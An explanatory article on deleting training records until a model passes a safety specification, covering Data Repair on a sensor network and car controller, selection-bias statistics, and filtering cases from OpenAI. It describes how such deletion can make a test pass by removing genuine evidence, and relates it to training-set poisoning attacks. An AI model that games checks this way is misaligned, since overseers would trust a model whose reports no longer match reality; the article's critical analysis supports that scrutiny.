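# Deleting training data to meet a safety specification: when it removes genuine evidence

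## What it means to delete data until a model passes

Deleting training data to meet a safety specification is a way of repairing a machine-learning model that has failed a test of that specification. Developers remove some of the training data, retrain the model on the rest, and repeat the test until it passes. Sometimes the deleted data were faulty, such as readings from a broken sensor, and the new model is more accurate than the old one. But sometimes the data were accurate, and the new model passes because it has lost information that its users or overseers needed. The test result can be the same in both cases, so the central question is what would show that a deletion removed errors rather than evidence.

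### Records, training and specifications

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written instructions. Each example is a record, such as a document, an image, a sensor trace, or a question with its answer. When the model makes mistakes during training, the training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the records. In the neural networks behind today's AI systems, these numbers are weights, the strengths of the connections between simple processing units. A large general-purpose model trains on billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

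At that scale it is hard to trace the effect of any one record, but a toy model shows how the fitted model depends on the data. Suppose a log records 200 attempts to send a message over a radio link between two weather stations, of which 50 succeeded and 150 failed. The usual way to fit a model to such a log is maximum likelihood, which picks the success probability that makes the logged results most probable. Here that is the observed share of successes, 50/200 = 0.25. If the attempts are independent, a message needs 1/0.25 = 4 attempts on average.

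Now delete 100 of the failures. The share becomes 50/100 = 0.5, and the model predicts 2 attempts. Nobody has touched the radio.

A specification is a stated, testable requirement that a trained model must meet. For the link, it might be that a message gets across in at most two attempts on average. The model trained on the full log fails, and the model trained on the shortened log just passes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification itself serves the user, the developer or society. Deleting records until a model passes changes the outcome of verification but does nothing for validation. Neither check, by default, covers whether the model that now passes is still accurate.

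### The cycle

Developers train a model on all the records and test it against a safety specification. If it fails, they delete records that seem responsible, chosen by hand or by an algorithm, then retrain the model and test it again. They repeat this until the model passes. This loop is deletion to specification. *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018) sets out a formal version called Data Repair, which seeks the smallest deletion that makes the retrained model pass.

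It is normal to alternate between testing a model and changing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers doing this in the later stages of training until the results show that the model meets the desired specifications. Deletion to specification differs because the developer changes the training data between tests. Enlarging the network or training it for longer leaves the evidence intact, whereas deleting records changes what the model can learn and, if no copy survives, what anyone who later audits the data can find out.

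The loop also never catches incorrect records that help the model pass, because the search for errors starts when the model fails and ends when it passes. If the logging software at the weather stations had written "delivered" for some messages that never arrived, those lines would stay in the log.

The search for records to delete doesn't have to consider whether they are correct. In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that finds the training examples most responsible for a set of failures and then erases their effect from the model. They describe it as agnostic about why a record does harm. An engineer needs only a list of failures to begin, but the method can select correct records for deletion as well as mislabelled ones.

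OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a low-stakes example of this cycle. Beginning with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. Staff traced the habit to a reward signal, a score that training uses to encourage some outputs over others, designed in this case to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. Answers that mentioned creatures scored well, and many examples with creature words turned up in later training data. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing those words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it still mentioned goblins when staff tested it, and they added a written instruction to reduce the mentions. Since the company changed both the reward and the data, a later model without the habit would not by itself show which change had worked.

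### Errors, rare truths and unwanted truths

Go back to the 100 failures deleted from the radio log. Quite different histories could lie behind them.

Perhaps the logging software hung and wrote "failed" 100 times for messages that nobody had sent. Those lines are errors. If there is a crash report for the hang, then the hang is an assignable cause, meaning a documented event that explains why these particular records are wrong. Deleting the lines gives a better estimate of two attempts, and the old figure of four was an artefact of the errors.

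Perhaps an ice storm coated the antenna for a day and the messages failed to arrive. Such days are rare, and their records look strange beside the rest of the log, but they are correct, and they are the only data the log has about ice.

Or the link may simply be poor, with failures on ordinary days. In that case, the deleted records were accurate, and whoever deleted them wanted a better number.

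The ice-storm failures and the ordinary failures are both genuine evidence, meaning records that correctly report something about the world, even if they are rare, unwelcome or both. The problem is hard because the deleted lines can look alike in every one of these histories, and the arithmetic and the passing result are the same. The only way to distinguish the histories is to look outside the log, for a crash report or a weather record, or for the absence of both. A small deletion is no safer than a large one in this respect, because the number of lines deleted has no bearing on whether they were true.

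Statisticians have long faced a similar problem with outliers, values that sit far from the rest of a sample. NIST, the US standards agency, advises in its statistics handbook that before considering removal, one should try to understand why the outliers appeared and whether similar values are likely to appear again. It adds that outliers are often bad data. If developers refused to delete anything, the hung logger's 100 phantom failures would stay in the model for good. But they also need to ask whether an event will recur, because the ice will come back, and a model with no record of it will be wrong on exactly the day when the stations most need the link. Recurrence can also be a reason to look again at a faulty record. If the same unreliable sensor will feed the finished system, the developers need to know how it goes wrong, whatever they do with its readings in training.

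Crude deletion rules are bad at separating faulty records from legitimate ones. When OpenAI searched its data for other creatures that had become verbal tics, it found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A rule that deleted every record that mentioned an odd animal would have removed those uses too.

### Three kinds of specification

Whether to delete true but unwanted data depends on what the safety specification is about. Nobody should delete it in the radio link example, but in some other cases deleting it can be acceptable.

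The specification that Ghosh and colleagues used for a network of wireless sensors is a claim about the world: a message from a distant node should reach the base station within 19 forwarding attempts. The model describes the network and is learned from logs of what the nodes did. If the model meets the requirement, an operator can draw conclusions about the network only to the extent that the model is accurate.

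Deleting data changes only the model, not the system it describes. If the deleted records were errors, removing them can correct the model so that a true claim about the system no longer looks false, but it cannot make a false claim true. Engineers could make such a claim true by using the altered model as a target and rebuilding the nodes until they forwarded messages at the rate it predicts.

Mistakenly deleting genuine evidence can harm whoever relies on the model. Suppose the 100 failures on the two-station link were ordinary ones, and an operator who trusts the repaired model because it passed its test sets the radio to give up after four attempts. The model predicts that the chance of losing a message is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, but the real chance is 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

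A safety specification can set rules for how a model should behave. For example, a health chatbot must not give dangerous advice, such as telling a diabetic to stop taking insulin. Developers now publish long lists of such rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the company's list is a target, not a claim that its models already behave that way. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the list, the company works to change either the behaviour or the list.

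Rewriting the requirement for the radio link would not get any more messages through. A specification for a model's conduct, however, describes the model itself, which the developer can change. Suppose a chatbot's training data include authentic forum posts in which people urge each other to give up insulin. If the developer deletes the posts and the retrained chatbot stops giving that advice, it actually meets the requirement, and the authenticity of the posts is no objection.

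A single post may contain both a reckless recommendation and a correct fact about what happens to blood sugar without insulin, so deleting it could leave a chatbot less able to warn people. Another worry is that a test only samples a model's behavior. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests models against its written rules. The test uses 596 short conversations to cover 225 clauses, and each conversation has a note on what compliance means in that case. A second model grades each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant. There are fewer than three conversations per clause on average, and most of the prompts are simple everyday ones, not attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe call the result a low-resolution view. A deletion could change how a model answers those prompts without changing its answers to harder ones.

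Some safety specifications require a model to lack a body of knowledge, for example about dangerous pathogens. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) counts this sort of filtering among the most common safeguards for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

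The excluded genomes are worth excluding because they are accurate, since a garbled genome would be of little use to someone trying to build a virus. The deletion is meant to remove true information, and the model passes if it does badly on an exam. Removing genuine evidence is therefore not a flaw in itself. The relevant questions are whether the deletion removed the right evidence and nothing else, and whether the people who need the information for defence still have it from another source. The first is difficult to answer because much of the material is dual-use. Casper and colleagues point out that some laboratory protocols serve both harmless and harmful experiments.

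### When the kinds mix

A requirement can combine a rule for conduct with a claim about the world, and its wording may not show this. "The car stops before it reaches a pedestrian" is partly a rule, since the controller has to brake, and partly a claim, since it depends on how far a braking car slides on a wet road. Deleting demonstrations by drivers who braked too late could turn a failed test into a pass, and may well improve the controller. Deleting records of unusually long slides could also turn that failure into a pass, but the road would be just as slippery and the controller would have less information about it.

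People could abuse this, or honestly deceive themselves with it. A drug company might require that its chatbot not alarm patients about a medicine, and delete case reports of liver damage to meet that requirement. The requirement is phrased as a conduct rule, and the deletion does change the chatbot's conduct. But it also removes evidence about whether the medicine damages livers, which no rule about tone can settle. It seems safer to classify a deletion by what the deleted records were about than by how someone phrased the requirement.

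When the deleted records were about the world, a pass cannot show that deleting them was a correction, because the model would pass whether the failures came from a hung logger, an ice storm or a bad link. For the two weather stations, one could get separate evidence by sending another 200 messages and counting how many arrive. If only about 50 arrive, the deleted failures were probably accurate evidence about the link. If about 100 arrive, the hung logger becomes a more likely explanation, but so does the ice storm unless someone runs the test in winter.

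## A network controller that passed after its failures were deleted

The radio link between the two weather stations is a simplified version of a case that Ghosh and colleagues worked through for a grid of nine wireless sensors. Their method, Data Repair, appears to be the first formal statement of deletion to specification for requirements written in logic. Four of the five researchers, including Ghosh and Lincoln, had already set out a shorter version in *Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models* and tried it on a car controller. *Debugging Machine Learning Models*, by Cadamuro, Gilad-Bachrach and Zhu (2016), dealt with the closely related problem of repairing training data so that a model predicts chosen test items correctly.

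### Repairing the model, the reward or the data

The models here are Markov decision processes, which consist of the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Maximum likelihood estimates these probabilities from logs, as it did for the radio link. A reward function assigns numbers to states or steps, and their total can represent a goal or something to keep low, such as the number of transmissions.

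Ghosh and colleagues write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for stating what a system will eventually do and with what probability. In one of their examples, a car behind a slow truck must, with probability above 0.99, eventually change lanes or slow down.

They offer three remedies for a model that fails. Model Repair edits the learned probabilities. Češka, Dehnert and colleagues (2019), in *Model Repair Revamped*, trace the model repair problem to 2011 and describe it as tweaking the probabilities until the model meets its specification. Reward Repair edits the reward function instead. In the example, a car learned its reward from a demonstration of safe overtaking, yet the best policy under that reward drove it into the van ahead. Raising the weight on distance to the nearest unsafe state from 0.29 to 0.39 made the car change lanes in time.

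Data Repair removes training records and leaves the model and the reward alone. Ghosh and colleagues use it when the other repairs have no solution.

### The fewest deletions that give a pass

Give every record i a variable pᵢ, which is 1 if the record stays and 0 if it goes. Retraining on the records that stay produces a model M(p). Data Repair is then the problem

maximise p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ², subject to M(p) ⊨ φ

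where φ is the requirement and ⊨ means "satisfies". Since each pᵢ is 0 or 1, the sum is just the number of records kept, so maximising it means deleting as few as possible. One optimisation sits inside another. For any selection of records, training finds the best-fitting probabilities, and an outer search looks for the largest selection whose trained model passes.

Ghosh and colleagues took this two-level structure from work on sabotage. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, considered an attacker who wants to steer a learned model towards a target while changing the training data as little as possible, to avoid detection. One of their examples uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the data slopes down by about 0.1 days a year, which indicates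 warming. The attacker wants the line to be flat. If the attacker minimizes the total size of the changes, the best attack alters one year's figure by a lot and leaves the other hundred alone.

Data Repair has the same form as the attacker's problem, with a safety requirement replacing the attacker's target and deletion replacing alteration. Neither problem includes a term for whether the changed records were true. The similarity doesn't make Data Repair an attack, since the same mathematics can also remove real errors. But making the fewest changes is weak reassurance, because a careful saboteur would also try to do that.

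### Turning the requirement into algebra

Trying every selection is infeasible, because even a log of 200 records has 2²⁰⁰ of them. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by using parametric model checking. An ordinary model checker calculates whether a model with known probabilities meets a requirement. A parametric one leaves some probabilities as variables and calculates a formula for the answer.

SRI International's *Systems and methods for machine learning using a trusted model*, a patent on the same method, explains the main step, removing states one at a time. Suppose a message moves from node A to node B with probability 0.9. At each later step, it stays at B with probability 0.5, moves to C with probability 0.4, or gets lost with probability 0.1. The chance that it ever gets from B to C is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5² × 0.4 + …, which adds up to 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. The checker can therefore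 erase B and draw a direct arrow from A to C with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Repeating this reduces the network to a single expression. If letters replace the numbers, that expression is a fraction built from those letters.

The same trick works for deletions, because each learned probability is a ratio of counts, and the counts depend on which records stay. Take a chain of four hops in which a node that fails to forward a message tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability f, a hop needs 1/f attempts on average and the whole journey needs 4/f. Suppose that 40% of the logged attempts succeeded and 60% failed. Keep all the successes and a fraction p of the failures. Retraining gives f = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6p), so the expected number of attempts is

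4/f = 4 × (0.4 + 0.6p)/0.4 = 4 + 6p

With the full log, p = 1 and the model predicts 10 attempts. If the requirement is at most 5 attempts, the condition becomes 4 + 6p ≤ 5, an inequality that a standard solver can handle. It holds when p ≤ 1/6, so meeting the requirement means deleting at least five of every six failures.

The formula also exposes a weakness. For any limit above 4, some value of p satisfies it, however bad the radios are.

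### From 100 attempts to 19

Ghosh and colleagues modelled a network laid out as a three-by-three grid. A message starts at node n33, out in the field, and has to reach n11, which passes it to the base station. A node that receives a message may ignore it or try to forward it to a neighbour. The requirement is that the expected number of forwarding attempts stays within a limit X by the time n11 has forwarded the message.

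With X = 100, the learned model passes without repair. With X = 40 it fails, but Model Repair fixes it by lowering the probability that nodes ignore a message, by 0.045 for the field and station nodes and by 0.04 for the others. With X = 19, Model Repair has no solution, because no permitted values of those two corrections lower the expected total enough.

So Ghosh and colleagues turn to the logs. They suppose that 40% of the records of forwarding show a success and 60% a failure. They also use records of messages ignored at n11 and at n32, a node near the source, where the learned chance of ignoring a message starts at 0.5. They don't give every record its own variable. Instead they sort the records by type and solve for three ratios, p, q and r, which enter the learned probabilities like this:

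- chance that forwarding succeeds = 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6p)
- chance that n11 ignores a message = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5q)
- chance that n32 ignores a message = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5r)

The solver returns p = 0.00001, q = 18.8129 and r = 18.813. Ghosh and colleagues report that the model trained on the corrected data meets the limit of 19, and putting the ratios back into the formulas shows how.

| Learned probability | Full log | After Data Repair |
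|---|---|---|
| Forwarding succeeds | 0.4 | 0.999985 |
| n11 ignores a message | 0.5 | 0.0505 |
| n32 ignores a message | 0.5 | 0.0505 |

Each retention ratio is the chance of keeping a record with one outcome divided by the chance of keeping a record with the other. If all the successful forwards are kept, about one in 100,000 failed forwards survives, so probably none would survive in a log of ordinary size. At n11 and n32, records of messages that the node did not ignore are nearly 19 times as likely to be kept as records of messages it ignored. If every record of the favoured type is kept, the deletion removes about 60% of the forwarding records and about 47% of the records of each node's decisions.

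The 2018 paper's wording could lead a reader to the opposite conclusion, because it defines p as p2/p1 and calls p1 and p2 the probabilities of *dropping* successful and failed forwards. Under that definition, p = 0.00001 would mean dropping successes 100,000 times as often as failures, and the learned chance of success could only fall below 0.4. The formula makes sense only if p1 and p2 are the probabilities of *keeping* a record. The error probably comes from the earlier paper, where Ghosh and colleagues used the reverse convention, with 1 meaning that a record was dropped.

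The value 0.00001 is also suspicious, because four of the eight variables in the patent's car example equal exactly that number. This suggests that it was the smallest value the solver was allowed to use. If so, the solver removed as many failed forwards as it could and still had to cut the ignored messages to get down to 19.

### What the repaired model would get wrong

The 40% and 60% are assumed figures in a demonstration, and nobody ran a real network on the result. If the log was accurate, though, the real network needs an average of 10 attempts per message on the four-hop chain, while the repaired model predicts 4.00006. If transmissions were the main drain on the batteries, an engineer who used the model to choose batteries that would last a year would see them run flat in under five months.

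Other requirements would now pass too, including ones nobody had in mind during the repair. The repaired model gives a 99.994% chance that a message crosses all four hops without a retry, when the real chance is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%.

The ignored messages are a partial exception, because in this model a node decides whether to ignore a message. Engineers might be able to reprogram n11 and n32 to match the repaired figure of 5%, but they can't do the same for transmissions that fail because of distance or interference.

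Ghosh and colleagues present Data Repair as a way to identify and drop corrupt records when noisy data have caused a model to violate its safety limits. If nearly all the logged failures were artefacts, the repaired model would be the accurate one. But the optimisation doesn't test whether they were. Anyone who accepts the repaired network model has to believe that about 99,999 of every 100,000 logged failures never happened and that the successes were recorded correctly.

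Sorting the records by type made this worse. The solver had one ratio for all failed forwards, so it could not treat a failure logged during a software crash differently from one logged on a normal day. Giving each record its own variable would not have helped by itself, because real and phantom failures count equally in the fit, as they did in the radio log.

The patent's car example shows how much the verdict depends on the requirement. The data are simulated traces of a car that comes up behind a slower vehicle, and the requirement is that it reduce speed with probability below 0.1. SRI International gives the formula for that probability. With all the data it works out at about 0.43, and with the repaired data at about 0.098. The repair keeps the traces in which the car completes a lane change and removes most of those in which it slows down. Yet the same document also considers the requirement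 that the car slow down with probability *above* 0.8. Data Repair aimed at that requirement would have to remove lane changes instead. The traces can't be noise or good data depending on which requirement someone typed in. (This controller is at least a case of conduct, so a car driven by the repaired model really would slow down less often, for better or worse.)

### Two brakes on deletion

One possible safeguard is a cap on how much data the repair may delete. Ghosh and colleagues report no such cap for the sensor network. SRI International tried one in the car example, and the repair had no solution when less than 20% of the data was available for deletion. That result could have served as a warning that the data were far from meeting the requirement. But the patent describes a procedure that starts with small corrections and, if they fail, relaxes the restriction and tries larger ones,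 so the cap only affects the order in which corrections are tried.

The other safeguard in Ghosh and colleagues' formulation is better. It lets a user fix pᵢ = 1 for any record known to be reliable, so that the repair can't delete it. Suppose engineers on the four-hop chain check a third of the failures against an independent source, such as the receiving nodes' own logs, and find them all genuine. With those records fixed, p can't go below 1/3, and the expected number of attempts can't go below 4 + 6 × 1/3 = 6. The method then correctly reports that no solution meets a limit of 5.

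However, the protection covers only records that someone has checked. If the engineers check a tenth of the failures at random and all are genuine, most of the rest are probably genuine too. The optimisation cannot use that inference, so it can still push p down to 0.1, which gives 4.6 attempts and a pass. The engineers would have to make the inference themselves and protect the unchecked failures as well.

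The patent's claims mention "dropping data points that are determined to be noisy or include errors". The patent also lists filtering against a model of the physical world and diagnosing malicious injections as possible adjustments to data. Steps like these could justify a deletion without relying on the test result, but the worked examples don't use them.

### Flagging records instead of deleting them

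Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, addressed a similar problem and handled the suspect records more carefully. Zhu also co-wrote Data Repair. They use a small set of trusted items, examples whose labels an expert has verified, instead of a logical requirement. Their algorithm, DUTI, finds the smallest set of label changes in the training data that would lead the retrained model to label the trusted items correctly. It then passes the affected records to an expert, who checks whether their labels are wrong. They call the earlier work by Ghosh and colleagues complementary to theirs and suggest combining the two.

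One experiment simulated an annotator with poor eyesight. A neural network labeled 400 blurred images of handwritten digits and got 133 wrong. Using 160 trusted images, DUTI proposed the correct label for more than half of the 133 within its first 200 suggestions. So a search that starts from a model's failures can find real errors when there are many of them.

That condition matters for judging all methods of this kind. Zhang and colleagues knew of no public dataset that recorded which labels had been wrong, so they simulated the errors. Tanno and colleagues, whose method erases the influence of harmful records, likewise report improvements where the training data contained noisy labels or inputs. An engineer can't infer from such results what happens when the data are clean and the failure has some other cause.

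Zhang and colleagues examine that situation in three examples. In the first, the true boundary between two classes is curved, but the model can only fit a straight one. In the second, the trusted items lie in a region with hardly any training data, so the model has to extrapolate. In the third, outcomes near the boundary are nearly random, and an overly flexible model fits the noise. The model gets trusted items wrong in all three, even though every training label is sound. When Zhang and colleagues ran DUTI on these examples, it flagged some of the sound training records each time.

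## How the deletion rule determines what the model gets wrong

If a developer deletes valid records like the ones DUTI flagged, the damage can range from a slightly noisier estimate to a badly wrong answer on the question being tested. The damage depends more on the information used to choose which records to delete than on how many are deleted.

Suppose a log holds records of 1,000 stops by a test car on wet roads. Each record gives the situation (the speed, the road surface) and the outcome (whether the car stopped within a set distance). In 100 records, the car did not stop within that distance. If every record is correct, as we assume for now, a model trained on the full log rightly learns a failure rate of 10%. The table compares three deletions.

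| Deletion | Records left | Over the limit | Learned rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.95 points |
| 80 of the 100 long stops | 920 | 20 | 2.2% | 0.48 points |
| Half of all records, at random | 500 | about 50 | about 10% | 1.34 points |
| Every wet-road record | 0 | 0 | none | none |

The standard error is the typical amount by which an estimate would vary by chance if the drivers repeated the tests. For a rate p learned from n records, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Randomly deleting 500 records only makes the estimate less precise. Removing the 80 long stops lowers the learned rate from the true 10% to 2.2% and also makes its standard error smaller. The true rate is about 16 standard errors away from the learned rate, so anyone who relied on the standard error would be confident in the wrong rate.

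### The selection formula

Write x for the situation and y for the outcome. Bayes' rule gives the rate that a model learns from the records that survive:

p(y | x, kept) = p(y | x) · P(keep | x, y) / P(keep | x)

The first factor on the right is the true rate. The fraction is the chance of keeping a record with this outcome divided by the chance of keeping any record from the same situation. On the wet road, the rule keeps a record of a long stop with probability 0.2, and it keeps records overall with probability 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92. The learned rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.2/0.92, or 2.2%.

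The formula gets simpler with odds, the chance of an outcome divided by the chance of its opposite. Dividing the formula for long stops by the formula for short ones cancels P(keep | x) and leaves

odds after deletion = odds before deletion × P(keep | x, long) / P(keep | x, short)

The last fraction is the retention ratio, here 0.2, which changes the odds from 100 to 900 into 20 to 900. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive the same relation in logarithms, where deletion adds the log of the retention ratio to the log-odds. They note that the relation still holds when the ratio differs from one situation to another.

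The odds form doesn't include the total number of deleted records, so a ratio of 0.2 changes the odds by the same factor in a log of a thousand records as in a log of a billion. This ratio reduces the rates of rare outcomes by the largest proportion, turning a true rate of 1% into 0.2%, but 50% into 17% and 90% into 64%. With a suitable ratio, deletion can produce any target rate above zero. If the specification allowed a rate of 1%, keeping 9 of the 100 long stops would be enough to pass. The solver in the sensor network did much the same when it set a ratio of 0.00001 for failed forwards.

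As with the radio log, the arithmetic is the same whether or not the deleted records were true. Even a developer who deletes only proven errors can make the model's estimate less accurate. Suppose a worn sensor misread 60 of the stops, reporting 30 short ones as long and 30 long ones as short. The mistakes cancel, so the estimate of 10% is still right. If engineers investigate only the stops recorded as long, they will find and delete the 30 false ones, leaving 70 long stops among 970 records, or 7.2%.

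### When it is safe to ignore a deletion

Statisticians studied this problem long before neural networks were trained on web data, because surveys and experiments also lose data. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) establishes the weakest general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing and always draw correct inferences. For methods based on likelihood, including the maximum likelihood fits used for the radio link, there are two such conditions. The data must be "missing at random", meaning that, given what was observed, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. The parameters that govern the loss must also be distinct from the ones the analyst wants to estimate.

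Deleting a random half of the log meets these conditions, as long as nobody chose the draw for its result. Input-based deletion, which uses only the speed or the road surface, also meets them if the aim is to learn the rate within each situation. Its retention ratio is 1 because long and short stops from the same situation are equally likely to be kept. Outcome-based deletion breaks the first condition because whether a record is deleted depends on its outcome, which is deleted with it.

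A logistic regression models the log-odds as a weighted sum of the inputs. If the true log-odds have that form and the ratio is the same in every situation, the model gets the baseline wrong but can still learn correctly how much a higher speed raises the odds of a bad outcome.

If the ratio varies, the model learns false causes. Suppose the 1,000 stops came from two test tracks, with 50 long stops among 500 at each. Staff at the first track delete 40 of their long stops, and staff at the second delete none. A model that knows which track each record came from will learn a rate of 2.2% at the first and 10% at the second, and an engineer might try to explain the difference by the track surface.

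*Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977; published in *Econometrica* in 1979) analyses the same mistake in studies of women's pay. Economists see market wages only for women who have jobs. If having children affects whether a woman works but not what an employer would pay her, children can still appear to lower wages in a regression on working women. Heckman traced this to a term missing from the regression, the average of the unmeasured influences on the outcome, which is no longer zero among the selected cases and changes with anything that affects selection.

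In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove the odds relation with a separate ratio for each group of people. They give the example of a Dutch tax-office system that chose which childcare benefit claims to audit and led to false fraud accusations against thousands of parents. Its data relied heavily on tips from citizens, and Favier and colleagues think it plausible that people reported non-Dutch parents more readily than Dutch ones for the same offence. If so, fraud had a higher retention ratio among non-Dutch parents, and a model trained on the data would have overstated their risk of fraud.

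When the outcome is a quantity instead of a yes or no, selection can also make a real effect look smaller. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, describe a sample restricted to people who earn less than $15,000. Well-educated people get into it only if they earn unusually little for their schooling, so education appears to raise income less than it does. Similarly, deleting every stop longer than some cut-off would leave only unusually short stops at high speeds, so the model would underestimate how much an extra 10 km/h lengthens a stop.

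Heckman's remedy estimates each record's chance of selection and adds the missing term back into the regression. It relies on assumptions about the unmeasured influences, such as the standard version's assumption that they are normally distributed. Winship and Mare caution that its results may be sensitive to violations of its assumptions about selection. The remedy also needs data that a careless deletion destroys. Heckman calls a sample censored if one can use it to estimate the chance that a given case would be observed, and truncated if one can't. A developer who deletes long stops but keeps a list of the speeds and surfaces of all 1,000 tests leaves a censored sample. If the developer deletes the records completely, the sample is truncated unless somebody wrote down the deletion rule.

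### How input-based deletion still does harm

A retention ratio of 1 leaves the learned rate unchanged only in situations that still have records. Methods for correcting selection usually assume that every case had some chance of being kept, a condition that *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) states explicitly. Deleting every wet-road record violates this condition because it makes P(keep | wet) zero. The selection formula then becomes 0/0, and the remaining data cannot be used to estimate the rate on wet roads.

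The model will still predict a rate for stops in the rain. Suppose the full log also holds 9,000 dry-road stops, of which 90 ran over the limit. A model trained only on those stops will probably predict about 1% in the rain too, because the rate in its training data is 1% and nothing in that data indicates that rain makes any difference.

Deleting only some of the records of a situation can still make a model's predictions worse if the model is too simple for the facts. Suppose the log has equally many stops from 10, 20 and 30 metres per second, and that the car needs 10, 40 and 90 metres to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. A developer fits a straight line to the full data, and it predicts 86.7 metres at the top speed, which is slightly too short. The developer then deletes nine in ten of the top-speed records at random and fits the line again. It now fits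 the slower stops more closely and predicts 76.7 metres at the top speed, although every surviving record is accurate and all three speeds are still in the log. A model with a squared term would predict 90 metres both times. Winship and Mare's result that selecting on the inputs is harmless also requires the model to be properly specified, and nobody can be sure that a large neural network is.

Deletion also changes the mix of cases, and a specification may depend on that mix. Across the 10,000 wet and dry stops, 190 were over the limit, or 1.9%, so the car fails a specification that allows 1.5%. If half of the wet-road records are deleted at random, about 140 stops over the limit remain among 9,500, which is just under 1.5%. The car now passes, although its rates on wet and dry roads have not changed.

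The same deletion does more harm if the model's inputs don't include whether the road is wet. The model then learns the blended rate for every stop. Long stops are more common on wet roads, so deleting wet-road records removes a larger share of the long stops than of the short ones. Given only the inputs the model receives, the retention ratio is about 0.77. A deletion rule therefore counts as input-based only if it depends solely on those inputs.

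### Reweighting the records that remain

Anyone who knows the retention ratio can undo its effect by weighting each surviving record of the depleted outcome by the inverse of that ratio. With a ratio of 0.2, each record counts five times, so the 20 surviving long stops count as 100 and the learned rate returns to 10%.

But the correction doesn't recover the lost information. If each long stop had a 0.2 chance of being kept, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.0 points, about the same as from a fresh log of 217 records. Deleting 80 records reduced precision as much as deleting nearly 800 at random would have.

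The loss is so large because the rarer outcome carries most of the information. King and Zeng (2001) use this to study war in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. Their data cover 303,814 pairings of countries in particular years, of which 1,042 were at war. They write that, with the right corrections, researchers could delete nearly 300,000 of the peaceful pairings with little effect on their conclusions. Fithian and Hastie go further and give priority to records whose outcomes were improbable under a preliminary model. Applied to the wet-road log, their rule would keep 90% of the long stops and 10% of the short ones. The remaining 180 records give a corrected estimate with a standard error of 1.34 points, as good as 500 records chosen at random and much better than the 920 left after deleting long stops. Deleting failures so that the log passes a test therefore removes the kind of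 record that these methods give priority to keeping.

King and Zeng's corrections work only if the analyst knows the true share of each outcome and the selection within each outcome is random or complete. A developer who deletes the 80 worst overshoots breaks the second condition. Reweighting would restore the 10% overshoot rate, but the model would learn that every overshoot is small.

The choice of correction also matters. Fithian and Hastie give an invented example in which eating oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. In a model fitted to the whole population without a term for that interaction, oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. If healthy people are deleted until they are equal in number to sick people, and the model's baseline is then adjusted for the known ratio, oatmeal appears to multiply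 the odds by 0.44. Weighting the records is safer here, and King and Zeng generally prefer it when the true share is known. However, according to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the errors from weighting can become very large when selection is strong. At the sensor network's ratio of 0.00001, each surviving failure record would need a weight of 100,000.

If a developer deleted data to meet a specification, reweighting the long stops restores the 10% rate, and the model fails the test again. Reweighting can only help with side effects, where the deletion shifted something the developer never meant to change.

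### The DALL·E 2 image filter

OpenAI ran into such a side effect in 2022. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company prepared hundreds of millions of captioned images for a model that generates pictures from text. OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images, and set them to catch nearly all such images even though this meant many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

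The filters selected training examples for deletion using only the images, not the captions. For a model that generates images, the caption is the situation and the image is the outcome, so this deletion was outcome-based. The same deletion would be input-based for a model that writes captions. The choice to filter on outcomes was deliberate, because the aim was to make violent and sexual images less likely whatever the caption.

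To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. The filtered copy produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy already drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew men almost exclusively. OpenAI offered two likely reasons. The dataset may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. Its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* again mentions biases that a filter may have learnt, and *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cautions that detectors of explicit images tend to flag women more than men.

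Word counts in the captions confirmed the shift, with the filters cutting the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The retention ratio of 0.86/0.94, or about 0.91, would turn an even split between the two words into 48 to 52. That shift seems too small to explain the nearly all-male executives. Either the ratio was much lower for some captions than on average, or the model exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

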